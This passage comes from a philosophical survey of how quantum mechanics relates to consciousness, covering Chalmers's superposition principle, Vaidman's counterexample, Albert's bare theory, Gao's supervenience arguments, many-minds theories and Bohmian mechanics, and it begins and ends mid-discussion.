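
Here the third system is in |−⟩ exactly when the first two differ, which gives the complete truth table for XOR, a basic operation in computing. So the third system rules out rival copying tables but also supplies a table for a more complicated computation. To exclude that computation, Mitra would have to add that only properties with several independent records count as memory. That rule is sensible, but it isn't part of the claim that awareness is entanglement.

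### Whether other branches can stand in for counterfactuals

Even if we agree to read the state in terms of bits, the other rows of the table describe what happens to machines in other branches. Mitra needs those rows to serve as counterfactuals about this machine, and it isn't clear that they can. If no branch ever contains a machine that receives a 1, it is still true that the NOT machine would turn a 1 into a 0, but that row is missing from the state.

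The table also loses rows because the sum covers only memories compatible with the present experience. For a robot that sees red, the sum includes small variations in the camera signal that all lead to seeing red, and it excludes every branch where the robot sees green. The instructions Bishop deletes are the ones for green, so the red rows are the same before and after the deletions, and the proposal can't explain why only the original robot should be conscious. Mitra acknowledges that the correlation doesn't fully define the algorithm.

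The sum can also be too short for a reason unrelated to the program. Suppose a simulated person runs on reliable hardware and receives a fixed recording of sensory input. At each step, nearly all the weight belongs to a single memory configuration, so the table has one significant row. If the same program were connected to a noisy camera, the table would have a huge number of significant rows. It would be strange if noise in the camera made the person conscious.

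On Mitra's view, the idle machines that worried Maudlin need not be idle, because the copies of Klara may be active in other branches. But those branches no longer have any effect on this one, and Maudlin's principle denies that causally isolated objects can affect an experience. Mitra can answer that the experience belongs to the whole sum, which includes those other branches. This answer is consistent, but it replaces a surprising dependence on idle machines with a surprising dependence on other branches.

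Mitra doesn't return to the white and black rooms to say which probability is right, but we can try to work it out from his proposal. In a few branches, a stray error affects only one of the two independent processors, whereas a dummy always copies the error, so the quantum states differ. But if that difference determines the answer, branches with very little weight raise the probability of black walls from 1/2 to 2/3 for observers in all the other branches.

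The table also depends on an assumption Mitra states when he sets up the sum, that every |E(b)⟩ describes the machine running the same algorithm reliably. This assumption selects the program before anyone reads the table. Without it, the labelling trick works again, because an environment that contains the machine's whole history is the sort of input list Chalmers used to show that a simple device could imitate a complicated one. Chalmers's condition about separate parts would block the trick here too, but then the arrangement of the parts would determine which program is running, and the entanglement would contribute little.

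### The preferred-basis problem

The two-table problem is one case of the preferred-basis problem in quantum theory. Something has to single out one basis for the state vector and one of the many ways to divide a composite system into subsystems. Mitra relies on the usual answer, decoherence, so he takes the bit strings from the "pointer basis", the set of states that survive interactions with the environment.

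Those interactions are part of the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a quantum state changes over time. Later in the same paper, however, Mitra calls the Hamiltonian redundant. He suggests that only a collection of algorithms exists, represented by quantum states, with no laws of evolution. The idea about awareness would be stronger without this step, because discarding the dynamics also removes the reason for reading the state in bits.

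Specifying the Hamiltonian as well as the state may not settle which computation is running. The physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh think that a state vector and a Hamiltonian are enough to describe the world, and that space and everything else emerge from them. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, argues that they aren't enough even to describe change. The transformation that turns today's state into tomorrow's leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, so in purely abstract terms, today's state and Hamiltonian are equivalent to those of any other date. To tell the dates apart, we have to know which operators represent positions and other physical properties.

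In 2025, Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio proposed, as a counterexample, what they consider a unique way of dividing the world into subsystems. Stoica replies that their method picks the division by specifying infinitely many numbers that describe entanglement. He argues that because entanglement changes over time, these numbers must follow a fixed schedule, come from one specially chosen moment, or conflict with what we observe. This account of their method comes from an opponent, but the problem he raises about time is serious for any such construction.

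### Stoica's argument about observers

Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, turns the same freedom of description against functionalism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics describes only relations, and many different sets of operators stand in the same relations to one another and to the Hamiltonian.
2. Each set gives its own account of space and particles, based on the same state vector.
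3. In some of these accounts there is a structure exactly like you, with a memory of a red apple on the kitchen table, but the apple is green or isn't there.
4. If structure alone made something an observer, all these structures would be observers.
5. Nearly all of them would be wrong about their surroundings, so you would have no reason to trust your own memory.

Since we evidently know things about the world, Stoica concludes that structure isn't sufficient for consciousness. In Stoica's view, only the structures that appear in one particular basis are conscious, because of something in the intrinsic nature of matter that no relation captures.

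Stoica (2023), in *Are observers reducible to structures?*, presents the argument as a theorem. He holds the observer's structure fixed, lets the rest of the world take every possible form, and weights these forms equally. If a property has n possible values, the observer's memory of it is correct with probability 1/n, the same as a random guess. He maintains that the result also holds in a classical world, so it wouldn't depend on quantum measurement.

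Stoica rejects the reply that memories are generally reliable because the universe began in a very orderly state. He argues that this state is orderly in our description but looks disorderly in most others. In his view, natural selection doesn't explain this reliability either, because badly informed structures may soon perish, but infinitely many more exist at every moment.

The equal weighting is easier to challenge. Stoica argues that any other weighting would covertly favour some descriptions. But the descriptions are all of one state, and nothing in physics makes them outcomes of a random draw. Someone who thinks physics favours one description has no reason to accept the figure of 1/n.

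Holding the observer fixed while everything else varies also raises a problem. Suppose a machine's sensor responds differently to red and green apples. That response is part of the Hamiltonian. If we swap the labels "red" and "green" but leave the machine alone, the sensor responds to the wrong colour, so the laws have changed. A relabelling that preserves both the machine and the laws must leave unchanged every outside property that could ever affect the machine. The machine would therefore still be right about whatever it can detect. Stoica avoids this by supposing that the observer is almost isolated from the rest of the world, but the memory of the apple exists only because the observer wasn't isolated earlier.

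This objection doesn't cover every case, because Stoica also allows descriptions in which the look-alike is made of different particles from the original. A functionalist who follows Chalmers can exclude many of these by requiring the parts of a computation to occupy separate regions of space. A look-alike whose parts are each spread across all of our space wouldn't qualify. Stoica would respond that the look-alike has its own "space", in which its parts are separate, and that relations alone don't make ours the real one.

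If Stoica is right, physics must include a further fact about which operators represent position. Textbook quantum mechanics already includes it as a postulate, as he points out. This fact could be about space without being about consciousness. The argument therefore counts against the view that any abstract pattern is enough for a mind, but it doesn't show that matter must have a hidden mental ingredient. Both of Mitra's theories need the same fact, because without it a state vector contains neither a definite memory nor a definite table.

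## What a machine in a superposition would experience

Even if physics settles which bits the silver-atom machine has and which program it runs, the total state after the measurement still contains two records. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers complains that Everett assigns a separate observer to each record without justifying why there isn't a single observer with a confused, superposed mind, or no observer at all. Roger Penrose had asked in 1989 why a conscious being should be aware of only one of the alternatives in a superposition, and thought a theory of consciousness would have to answer this. Chalmers believes his own theory, on which experience depends on computation, gives the answer Everett needs.

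### Chalmers's superposition principle

Chalmers argues that if a system in physical state P gives rise to a certain experience, a system in a superposition of P with states orthogonal to P also gives rise to that experience.

P completely describes the system's own physical state, and the experience is everything one subject experiences at that moment. A single subject can't have two such experiences at once. So if a machine is in a superposition of reading 0 and reading 1, there must be at least two subjects, one for each record.

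The argument for the principle has five steps:

1. A computer in state P runs a program. Its physical substates therefore correspond to the program's states, and the causal relations between them correspond to the program's rules.
2. For each substate S of this computer, we can define a substate S′ of the superposed computer. The superposed computer is in S′ if the part of its state that lies along P is in S.
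3. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the changes from one S′ to the next mirror the changes from one S to the next.
4. The superposed computer therefore runs the program too.
5. By the principle of organisational invariance, it gives rise to a subject with the same kind of experience.

Projecting one state onto another means taking the part of the first that lies along the second. If a register is in the state 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, its projection onto |0⟩ is 0.6|0⟩, because |1⟩ has no component along |0⟩.

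Chalmers concludes that Everett's interpretation needs no special law to connect superpositions with minds. He also thinks the argument avoids the preferred-basis problem, because it doesn't imply that the minds in the superposition's separate components are the only ones. He says the whole superposition could "perhaps" have a mind too, but he expects any such mind to be incoherent, since decoherence leaves the organised structure in the components. He thinks asking why my mind isn't the superposed one is like asking why I am not a mouse.

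The principle does not depend on the amplitudes. If 0.9999 of the weight belongs to the record 0 and 0.0001 to the record 1, the machine still gives rise to both experiences, as it would with equal weights. Chalmers considers probability the most serious difficulty for Everett's theory. He suggests that one is more likely to be a mind in a region of high squared amplitude, but he doesn't know what would justify this.

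### Where the argument goes wrong

*Chalmers on Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics* (Byrne and Hall 1999) argues that Chalmers's argument fails and that we should reject every interpretation like Everett's. Chalmers conceded in an online reply that his argument contains a mistake, though not the one Byrne and Hall had identified. The physicist Jacques Mallah had been the first to tell him about the mistake he conceded.

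The mistake is in step 3, where Chalmers assumed that projecting a state and then letting it evolve gives the same result as letting it evolve and then projecting it. This is false in general. For example, the Hadamard gate swaps |0⟩ and |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. If a one-bit register starts in |+⟩, projecting it onto |0⟩ and then applying the gate leaves it in |+⟩, but applying the gate and then projecting leaves it in |0⟩.

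- If we project onto |0⟩ first, we get |0⟩/√2, which the gate turns into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/2.
- If we apply the gate first, we get |0⟩, and projecting onto |0⟩ changes nothing.

The results differ because the |1⟩ term interferes with the |0⟩ term. Chalmers wanted to treat the |0⟩ term as a separate computer, but with this interference its changes no longer follow the original program.

Chalmers suggests restricting the principle to superpositions that have decohered. Suppose the environment has recorded the bit:

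(|0⟩|ε₀⟩ + |1⟩|ε₁⟩)/√2

If we instead project onto the environment state |ε₀⟩, either before or after applying the gate to the register, we end up with (|0⟩ + |1⟩)|ε₀⟩/2. The gate acts only on the register, so it can't move amplitude from one environment record to the other. The two components therefore evolve separately for as long as the records last.

With this restriction, the argument covers an ordinary computer but not a well-isolated quantum computer during a calculation. Chalmers said he hadn't worked out all the details. In *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) say the modern version of Everett's theory relies on the same two ideas: decoherence picks out the branches, and a form of functionalism lets patterns in the quantum state count as real things. They note that this functionalism is still controversial.

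### A computer that squares 5 and 10

A second difficulty, independent of interference, is that the principle leads to a contradiction if it applies to every quantum state. Vaidman (2001), who defends Everett's theory, shows this at the start of *Byrne and Hall on Everett and Chalmers*.

Let |P⟩ be the state of a classical computer while it calculates the square of 5, and let |Q⟩ be its state while it calculates the square of 10. At each moment the two calculations need different register contents, so |P⟩ and |Q⟩ are orthogonal. Now form two superpositions:

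|R₊⟩ = (|P⟩ + |Q⟩)/√2

|R₋⟩ = (|P⟩ − |Q⟩)/√2

|R₊⟩ is a superposition of |P⟩ with an orthogonal state. According to the principle, a computer in |R₊⟩ therefore calculates the square of 5. But |R₊⟩ and |R₋⟩ are also orthogonal to each other, so we can apply the principle again, this time starting from |R₊⟩. Any superposition of |R₊⟩ with |R₋⟩ must also calculate the square of 5. One such superposition is

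(|R₊⟩ − |R₋⟩)/√2 = |Q⟩

So a computer in |Q⟩ is calculating the square of 5, even though somebody has typed 10 and the output will be 100. If the two calculations belonged to conscious programs, a machine running one would have the experiences of the other.

Polarised light behaves in a similar way. Two crossed polarising filters let no light through, but adding a third filter between them at 45 degrees lets through a quarter of the light that passed the first. Projecting |Q⟩ directly onto |P⟩ likewise gives zero. Applying the principle twice is like adding the middle filter, because it projects |Q⟩ onto |R₊⟩ and then onto |P⟩, which gives |P⟩/2, with weight 1/4.

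Vaidman avoids the contradiction by applying the principle only when P "is not a superposition". We can then start from |P⟩ or |Q⟩ but not from |R₊⟩.

But |P⟩ equals (|R₊⟩ + |R₋⟩)/√2, so each pair of states can be written as superpositions of the other, and something outside the algebra has to make |P⟩ and |Q⟩ the basic states. Vaidman reports that Byrne and Hall had considered a version of the principle like his own and rejected it because Chalmers denies that there is a preferred basis. Vaidman agrees that the repair needs a preferred basis, but proposes that Chalmers could take it from his theory of consciousness, as long as he doesn't claim to find it in the Schrödinger equation.

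That proposal is nearly circular. Chalmers wanted to derive a superposed machine's experiences from the computations it runs. If we must know which states go with a single experience before we can say which computations the machine runs, the argument assumes part of its conclusion. Vaidman partly admits this when he says that Chalmers's "independent grounds" probably depend on our own experience more than his readers might imagine.

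Chalmers hoped that decoherence would solve this problem too, because components that evolve independently would give him the preferred basis he needs. But independence alone isn't enough, because |R₊⟩ and |R₋⟩ also evolve independently if neither calculation ever repeats a state. Projecting onto the set of states that |R₊⟩ passes through gives the same result whether we do it before or after any step. |P⟩ and |Q⟩ are preferred because the surroundings record the register bits but not the sign between the terms. The repaired principle therefore has to mention these records.

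### Carrying beliefs over from collapse theories

One of Byrne and Hall's broader objections, which apply to any theory like Everett's, concerns perception. If you seem to see a voltmeter needle pointing to 10 but there is no preferred basis, the needle isn't pointing to 10 or anywhere else. In a passage Vaidman quotes, they conclude that perceptual experience is "(more or less) entirely illusory". Vaidman's answer again relies on a preferred basis. With one, the needle does point to 10, and in parallel worlds it points to other numbers, so the perception is not an illusion.

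Another objection is to drawing conclusions about Everett's theory from collapse theories such as textbook quantum mechanics. Everett's theory has the same quantum states as the textbook theory but different rules for how they change. Even if a certain brain state in the textbook theory is a belief that the atom was up, Byrne and Hall see no guarantee that it is the same belief, or any belief, in Everett's.

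Vaidman grants the general point but thinks the two theories' rules are similar enough here, since they are identical between measurements. In the textbook theory, an observer in state φ who believes that the result was up writes "up" in her lab book, and the Schrödinger equation takes φ to the same action in Everett's theory. He thinks this justifies calling φ a belief under both theories.

For a functionalist this is a good reason, since a state counts as a belief largely because of what it leads someone to do. But in the textbook theory the wave function collapses, so φ never occurs in a superposition with a state of believing "down", and the theory doesn't settle the disputed case. We need to know whether φ still plays its usual causal role when the other term is present, which Chalmers's projection step was meant to establish. Once decoherence has separated the terms, φ does play this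 role, at least very nearly. So Vaidman's reply works for ordinary observers, but only with Chalmers's repair.

His reply also suggests that the preferred basis comes from the states the textbook theory allows large objects to be in, which don't include |R₊⟩. But the textbook theory uses collapse to exclude |R₊⟩, and Everettians reject collapse, so they need decoherence for this purpose too.

Byrne and Hall add that the textbook theory attaches probabilities to results and that Everett's theory has no equivalent. Vaidman appeals to the fact that each of an observer's successors is uncertain until she looks. He has to postulate that each successor's confidence should match the Born weight of her branch, but he points out that the textbook theory postulates its probabilities too. That is a fair answer to the charge that Everett's theory has less content, though it doesn't explain why the weights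 should guide anyone's expectations.

Vaidman thinks Everett's theory would be preferable even without a full account of how quantum states relate to experience, because it avoids randomness and action at a distance. In an earlier version of the paper, he mentions that the quantum states for different experiences always overlap slightly, but he neglects the overlaps because they are so small. The superposition principle alone doesn't justify neglecting small amplitudes, so this step also depends on treating Born weights as a measure of what matters.

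### A machine that reports a result it doesn't have

The philosopher David Albert described a very different reading of the total state, called the bare theory, in 1992. Jeffrey Barrett defines it in *The bare theory and how to fix it* as standard quantum mechanics without the collapse rule but with the textbook rule for definite properties. Under that rule, called the eigenvalue-eigenstate link, a system has a definite value of a property only if its state makes a measurement certain to give that value. The bare theory adds no worlds, minds or hidden variables.

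A register in |0⟩ definitely holds 0. When it is in a superposition of holding 0 and holding 1, under the rule we can't say that it holds 0, that it holds 1, that it holds both or that it holds neither (Bub, Clifton and Monton, 1998, *The Bare Theory Has No Clothes*).

It seems obvious that this can't be our situation, since we always find that our measurements have results. Albert's reply depends on the flag bit that the silver-atom machine uses to show that it has written something. Suppose that after each measurement the machine checks its register and, if it finds either a 0 or a 1, writes "yes" in answer to the question "Do you have one definite result?" A machine that works properly obeys two rules:

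|↑⟩|0⟩|ready⟩ → |↑⟩|0⟩|yes⟩

|↓⟩|1⟩|ready⟩ → |↓⟩|1⟩|yes⟩

If the atom started in a superposition, linearity then gives

(0.6 |↑⟩|0⟩ + 0.8 |↓⟩|1⟩) |ready⟩ → (0.6 |↑⟩|0⟩ + 0.8 |↓⟩|1⟩) |yes⟩

The "yes" is the same in both terms, so it factors out. By the textbook rule, the machine definitely reports that it has one definite result, but the same rule implies that it has no such result. Albert concludes that an observer in this state would be radically deceived about her own mind, and that our conviction that measurements have outcomes might be a delusion that the Schrödinger equation produces.

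The same reasoning applies to other questions that have the same answer in both terms. The last column of the table shows what the bare theory implies for a machine that has measured an atom in a superposition.

| Question to the machine | If the atom was up | If the atom was down | If the atom was in a superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have one definite result? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did a second measurement agree with the first? | yes | yes | yes |
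| Does another machine's result agree with yours? | yes | yes | yes |
| Which result did you get? | 0 | 1 | no definite answer |

Chalmers and Albert both start from linear quantum dynamics and the same total state. On Chalmers's principle there are two subjects, each of whom has a result and reports it correctly, whereas in the bare theory that Albert describes there is one observer, who falsely reports having a definite result.

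### How much the "yes" means

Albert assumes that an honest machine should answer correctly when it has a definite result. Bub and colleagues point out that one could equally require it to answer correctly when it has none. For the register by itself, a machine that correctly writes "no" for both |+⟩ and |−⟩ must, by linearity, also write "no" for |0⟩, because |0⟩ = (|+⟩ + |−⟩)/√2. That answer is wrong, because the machine has a definite result when the register is in |0⟩.

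No machine can get both kinds of case right. The states |0⟩ and |+⟩ overlap, but writing "yes" for one and "no" for the other would produce final states with no overlap, and the Schrödinger equation preserves overlaps. The bare theory therefore doesn't predict the answer "yes" until we specify how the machine works. Bub and colleagues accept that a defender of the theory can settle this by observation, since people with definite beliefs don't report lacking them. They add that choosing one kind of wiring picks out a basis, so the bare theory needs as much extra structure as its rivals.

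Magnus (2004) draws a stronger conclusion in *The price of insisting that quantum mechanics is complete*. He argues that part of what it means to say "I have a definite result" is that one would deny it if one had none. Since no quantum system can both affirm that it has a definite result when it does and deny it when it doesn't, he concludes that the machine's "yes" can't mean that it has a definite result, and that the bare theory contradicts itself when it treats the "yes" as a belief with that content. Magnus then imagines a successor, the Stripped Theory, in which nobody can believe or even meaningfully claim that anything has a definite value. He admits that the Stripped Theory is also nonsense by its own standards.

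Magnus seems to be right about actual machines. An engineer would say that the flag bit shows that a write operation has finished. It doesn't test for superposition, which would take an interference experiment on the register and the atom together. Interpreting the flag as the belief "I hold one result rather than a superposition" reads far more into the bit than its use supports. On the engineer's reading, the supposed delusion is just a correct record that the machine has written something.

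The philosopher Paul Skokowski also denies that the observer is deceived. He argues that if we follow an observer's belief states carefully as they evolve, she doesn't end up with the false belief that Albert attributes to her. One way to see why is to ask what introspection responds to. Albert's result requires the introspective state to be exactly the same in both terms, or it wouldn't come outside the bracket. People usually find out that they have a definite belief by noticing what they believe. If the machine's check similarly produces "yes, a 0" in one term and "yes, a 1" in the other, the check joins the superposition:

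0.6 |↑⟩|0⟩|yes, a 0⟩ + 0.8 |↓⟩|1⟩|yes, a 1⟩

By the textbook rule, this machine has no definite introspective state with either content. A defender of the bare theory can still say that the two states have the "yes" alone in common, but it is doubtful whether that "yes" is a belief anybody holds.

### Results that nobody has

Bub and colleagues think the decisive problem for the bare theory is that we take ourselves to have particular results. After measuring an atom, an experimenter believes either that it was up or that it was down. In the bare theory, she is definitely convinced that she has one of these beliefs, but never definitely convinced that she has either one in particular. They stress that this is logically consistent, because failing to believe that one has a belief differs from believing that one lacks it, but it is unlike any state we find ourselves in.

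Asking about a long series of measurements doesn't help. An experimenter who had measured infinitely many atoms would definitely answer "yes" to "Did you sometimes get 'up'?", but she still couldn't definitely say whether she got "up" on the thirteenth trial.

Magnus doesn't think strangeness alone refutes a theory. When a child tells us about a vampire outside her window, we explain why she believes in it without looking for a vampire. The bare theory might likewise explain why we believe we got particular results when we didn't. But physicists accept quantum mechanics because of such results, for example that 49% of the atoms in some run were up. If the bare theory is true, nobody has ever obtained that figure. Barrett calls a theory like this empirically incoherent, meaning that it could be true, but if it were, we would have no evidence for it. Magnus compares the evidence to a ladder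 that one kicks away after climbing it, and suggests that someone might go on accepting quantum mechanics without it. But that evidence was their only reason for accepting the theory.

The bare theory can't recover the statistics either, except in the ideal case of infinitely many measurements. If the machine measures 10,000 silver atoms and writes "yes" when between 35% and 37% of them were up, about 0.96 of the Born weight goes with "yes" and the rest with "no". By the textbook rule, the machine then has no definite answer. Measuring more atoms brings the weight of "yes" closer to 1, but any finite number leaves some weight on "no".

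A similar problem affects even the simplest report. Albert himself noted that the universe is very unlikely to be in a state in which a given observer definitely exists. In some terms of the total state, nobody built the silver-atom machine, and in others its power failed before the measurement. Even if those terms have a combined weight of only 0.0001, the question "Does the machine report that it has a result?" has no definite answer. The bare theory was supposed to explain why observers always report definite results, and it can't do this unless every part of the total state contains the observer and the report. According to Magnus, Barrett regards this objection as decisive. It is hard to see a reply, because loosening the rule to ignore small weights would add something to a theory that was supposed to need no additions.

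Bub and colleagues recommend giving up the textbook rule and making belief, or its physical basis, a property that always has a definite value. The silver-atom machine would then hold 0 36% of the time and 1 64% of the time, and its reports would be true. They note that Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer had already used the example in 1988 to reach a similar conclusion. If there is no collapse and observers are right when they report a definite belief, then the total state doesn't fix that belief, and a complete description must specify it separately. This follows if there is only one observer with one belief. Everettians who accept Chalmers's repaired principle don't need to specify the belief separately, because they hold that both beliefs exist and that each report is true of the branch in which the machine makes it.

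## Branch, whole wave function or particle positions as the basis of experience

The philosopher Shan Gao treats such proposals as rival answers to a single question: which physical state does an observer's mental state supervene on? Gao (2019), in *The measurement problem revisited*, starts with three assumptions that can't all be true:

1. An observer's mental state supervenes on her wave function.
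2. The wave function always follows the Schrödinger equation.
3. A measurement doesn't turn one observer into several.

Suppose the silver atom is equally likely to be up or down. After the machine has measured it, the two are in the state

(|↑⟩|0⟩ + |↓⟩|1⟩)/√2

If all three assumptions hold, there is one machine with one mental state, which depends on the whole sum. The two records have the same status in the sum, so the machine can't be aware of just one of them. But observers find only one result. A different assumption fails in each of the main quantum theories, which removes the conflict, so each theory needs its own link between physics and experience.

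| Theory | Rejected assumption | What fixes experience | Observers after the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett's | 3 | one branch of the wave function | two, one for each record |
| Collapse theories | 2 | the whole wave function | one, once a single record has nearly all the weight |
| Bohm's | 1 | particle positions, alone or with the wave function | one, whose record depends on where the particles are |

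Oldofredi (2019), in *Some remarks on the mentalistic reformulation of the measurement problem*, objects that the measurement problem isn't about minds. In Maudlin's standard version, the wave function is a complete description and follows the Schrödinger equation, yet each measurement has a single result. A Geiger counter is enough to raise this problem, and a theory that gives the counter a definite reading solves it. Gao thinks that Maudlin's version assumes a link to experience, and that all we know for certain is that we experience one result. This could be true even with two physical readings, if a mind attached itself at random to one of them.

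Oldofredi seems right that a theory should account for a printout nobody reads. But we can infer what a machine is aware of from a definite printout only if awareness depends on that kind of physical fact. French's *Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics*, a review of a 2022 collection edited by Gao, describes an opposing chapter by the philosopher Peter Lewis. Lewis thinks "experience" no more belongs among the basic terms of a physical theory than "measurement" does.

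### Swapping the branches

Gao argues that Everett's link violates supervenience. If we apply a NOT gate to the register and a similar operation to the atom, each term becomes the other:

|↑⟩|0⟩ → |↓⟩|1⟩

|↓⟩|1⟩ → |↑⟩|0⟩

The sum is the same as before. (If the environment has recorded the result, the operation must also exchange |ε₀⟩ and |ε₁⟩, which the Schrödinger equation allows but is hopeless in practice.) In Everett's theory the wave function is the complete physical description, so nothing physical has changed. But the observer in one branch was aware of 0 and is now aware of 1, while the observer in the other branch has changed from 1 to 0. Gao concludes that mental states can change without any physical change.

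The example works only if the weights are equal. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the swap raises the weight of the record 0 from 0.36 to 0.64, which is a physical change. This may not be a serious restriction, because if the environment divides the state into 25 branches of weight 0.04, nine with the record 0 and sixteen with the record 1, then swapping one of the nine with one of the sixteen again leaves the total state unchanged.

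An Everettian can reply that there is one experience of 0 and one of 1 both before and after the swap. Gao thinks this deprives observers of identity over time, which he takes to be inconsistent with experience and with the predictions of quantum mechanics. If we applied the same gates to a machine with a single branch, its awareness would certainly have to change from 0 to 1, but the total state would change too.

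The reply can accept that observers persist. Imagine two identical robots in a room, one on the left holding 0 and one on the right holding 1. They swap places, and each flips its bit on the way. Each robot's experience has changed, but a list of what is where would be the same as before, with a 0 on the left and a 1 on the right. Nobody would infer from this that the robots' experiences don't depend on their physical states. To tell which robot is which, we have to look at how they moved.

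Gao holds that in classical physics, whatever supervenes on a part of a system also supervenes on the whole. He could say that a full classical description keeps track of which atom is which, but it does this by following the atoms' paths, and the branches have a history too. The swap takes time because quantum states change continuously, and the branches might pass through other definite configurations on the way, as the robots do. In that case the total state changes and then changes back, so the physical history shows the swap.

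If the total state instead stays constant throughout, whatever one term loses, the other must gain at the same moment, so halfway through the swap both terms are superpositions of both records. Neither term then contains a machine with a definite memory, and it is doubtful whether anyone could follow a single observer through the swap.

Gao (2017), in *Failure of psychophysical supervenience in Everett's theory*, requires that no individual mind in a system can change unless the system's physical properties change. An Everettian doesn't need a requirement this strong. *Global supervenience and identity* distinguishes local supervenience principles, which compare individual objects, from global ones. An Everettian can accept the global principle that two worlds with the same physical history contain the same experiences, and the swap doesn't violate that principle.

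Gao's book *The Meaning of the Wave Function* (2016) rejects the appeal to the whole set of experiences, arguing that the set isn't a mental state because no observer has access to any experiences but her own. But supervenience doesn't require anyone to have access to the whole set, and nobody has access to both robots' experiences either.

The total state can be divided into components in many ways, and Gao (2025) argues in *Consciousness Defies Functionalism in Many Worlds* that functionalism can't explain why experience appears only in the decohered ones. If the other components contain only simple organisation, functionalism implies that they have simple experiences, and we don't observe any. But nobody in a decohered branch could observe them. The existence of simpler minds elsewhere wouldn't change our own experience, and the same is true of Chalmers's question about why I am not a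 mouse.

### Adding minds to the wave function

Gao's argument shows that the total state at a single moment doesn't determine which later observer continues which earlier one. Albert and Loewer (1988) had already built a theory around facts of this kind in *Interpreting the many worlds interpretation*. They objected to the idea that whole worlds split, because splitting seems to create new mass and energy and needs a preferred basis. It also makes every result certain to occur, so it is unclear what could have a probability of 0.36.

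They begin with a simpler theory, which *Locality and Mentality in Everett Interpretations I* (Felline and Bacciagaluppi, 2013) sets out in detail. In this theory, every sentient physical system has one nonphysical mind, which is never in a superposition. When the silver-atom machine measures an atom with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, its mind (if it has one) goes to the branch with record 0 with probability 0.36 or the branch with record 1 with probability 0.64, and then follows that branch. The machine in the other branch has no mind but behaves just as it would with one.

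If a second machine measures the same atom, the two registers agree in every branch. But if the machines' minds jump to branches independently, they land in the same branch with probability 0.36² + 0.64², or about 0.54. In the other 46% of cases, each mind receives reports from what Albert calls a mindless hulk, a machine whose mind is in the other branch.

Felline and Bacciagaluppi think the deeper problem is that the machine's mind does not supervene on its physical state. The same physical state is compatible with the machine's only mind being aware of 0 or of 1, so we could not learn what that mind believes by examining the machine.

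Albert and Loewer therefore give each sentient system infinitely many minds. Each mind still jumps at random, but 36% of them become aware of 0 and 64% become aware of 1, so every branch has minds. The physical state determines these proportions but not which minds end up in which branch. Hemmo and Pitowsky, in *Probability and Nonlocality in Many Minds Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, point out that a mind in one branch could change places with a mind in the other without any physical difference. This resembles Gao's swap, except that Albert and Loewer accept the consequence.

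In return, they get real probabilities. Before the measurement, each mind has a 36% chance of becoming aware of 0, and it can sensibly wonder what it will see. They also consider a version in which each mind exists only for an instant and none continues another. The physical state then determines everything about the minds, but the "I" in "I will probably see 1" no longer refers to anyone who will exist to see the result.

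The philosopher Michael Lockwood wanted persisting minds that supervene completely on brain states. Hemmo and Pitowsky doubt that this is possible. Suppose the assignment of minds to brain states is fixed in advance. According to a theorem by the physicist John Bell, no such assignment can reproduce the correlations between distant measurements unless the results in one place depend on what someone chooses to measure in the other. So in Lockwood's theory, the paths of Alice's minds would depend on Bob's choices far away. If the minds don't persist, this dependence disappears, but the theory also loses its probabilities.

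Critics also question how far the mental supervenes on the physical, even with infinitely many minds. Felline and Bacciagaluppi report Barrett's observation that the minds' independent random jumps could in principle give proportions other than 36% and 64%, although the probability of this is zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton concludes that the theory is as bad as the version with one mind, because supervenience can't allow exceptions. Felline and Bacciagaluppi disagree, since the physical state explains a great deal about the minds in this theory and almost nothing in the one-mind version. Their reply seems fair, but the minds themselves are a greater problem because they are nonphysical, infinite in number and subject to their own law of chance.

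The theory leaves open whether a mind's experience depends on the machine's bits alone or on its atoms as well. But it implies that, in Mitra's reset machine, a mind that has followed a branch where a disaster is coming stays in that branch after the machine erases its memory. The mind will therefore face the disaster, even if memory alone fixes what its experience is like at each moment.

The postulate also leaves unclear which machines would have minds, since it refers only to "sentient" systems. Papineau's *Many Minds are No Worse than One* ties experience to physical complexity instead. On his version, any continuous physical system complex enough to form records and use them to guide behaviour has experiences, and branching produces more such systems. A machine that acts on its memory might then have experiences without any nonphysical additions, though Papineau has to explain probability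 in some other way.

### A memory made of particles

Albert and Loewer (1989), in *Two No Collapse Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, present their theory alongside one that Louis de Broglie suggested and David Bohm developed. Bohm's theory adds particles that always have definite positions. The wave function ψ follows the Schrödinger equation and guides them. Leaving spin aside, the velocity of particle k is

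dQₖ/dt = (ħ/mₖ) Im(∇ₖψ/ψ)

where mₖ is the particle's mass, ħ is a constant of nature, ∇ₖψ describes how ψ varies with that particle's position, and Im means the imaginary part. The right-hand side depends on the actual positions of all the particles at once. If the squared size of ψ gives the probabilities of the particles' initial positions, it also gives them at every later time, so the theory reproduces the usual statistics.

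Suppose the machine stores a 0 as electric charge on the left of a memory cell and a 1 as charge on the right. After the machine has measured the silver atom, the wave function has two packets, one for each record. But the charge is in only one place, on the left with probability 0.36 or on the right with probability 0.64. Lazarovici (2019) explains in *On the measurement process in Bohmian mechanics (with a reply to Gao)* that the other packet is almost zero at the particles' actual positions, so it hardly affects how they move, and decoherence reduces its influence further.

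The machine therefore has a single memory configuration, as it would in classical physics. Mitra's reset machine can't use other branches to escape a disaster, because the asteroid's particles are either on course for the Earth or not.

Both packets still exist, however, so someone who accepts Bohm's theory has to decide what part the wave function plays in experience. In *Can Bohm's theory really solve the measurement problem?* (2016), an online exchange with Lewis, Gao argues that if the machine's experience depended on the whole wave function as well as the particles, it would include a contribution from the superposition and wouldn't match either record. Bohm held in 1952 that the particles select one packet, and that this packet determines the result the observer finds.

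Gao reports an objection to Bohm's view by the philosopher Harvey Brown and David Wallace. If the atom is certain to be up, the wave function has a single packet, which represents a machine that reads 0. If the atom is instead in a superposition, the particles may end up in the packet for 1, but the packet for 0 still exists, with the same structure, and evolves as it did when it was alone. If that packet was enough to represent a machine reading 0 in the first case, it is hard to see why the absence of particles should change this in the second.

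### Machines in the empty packets

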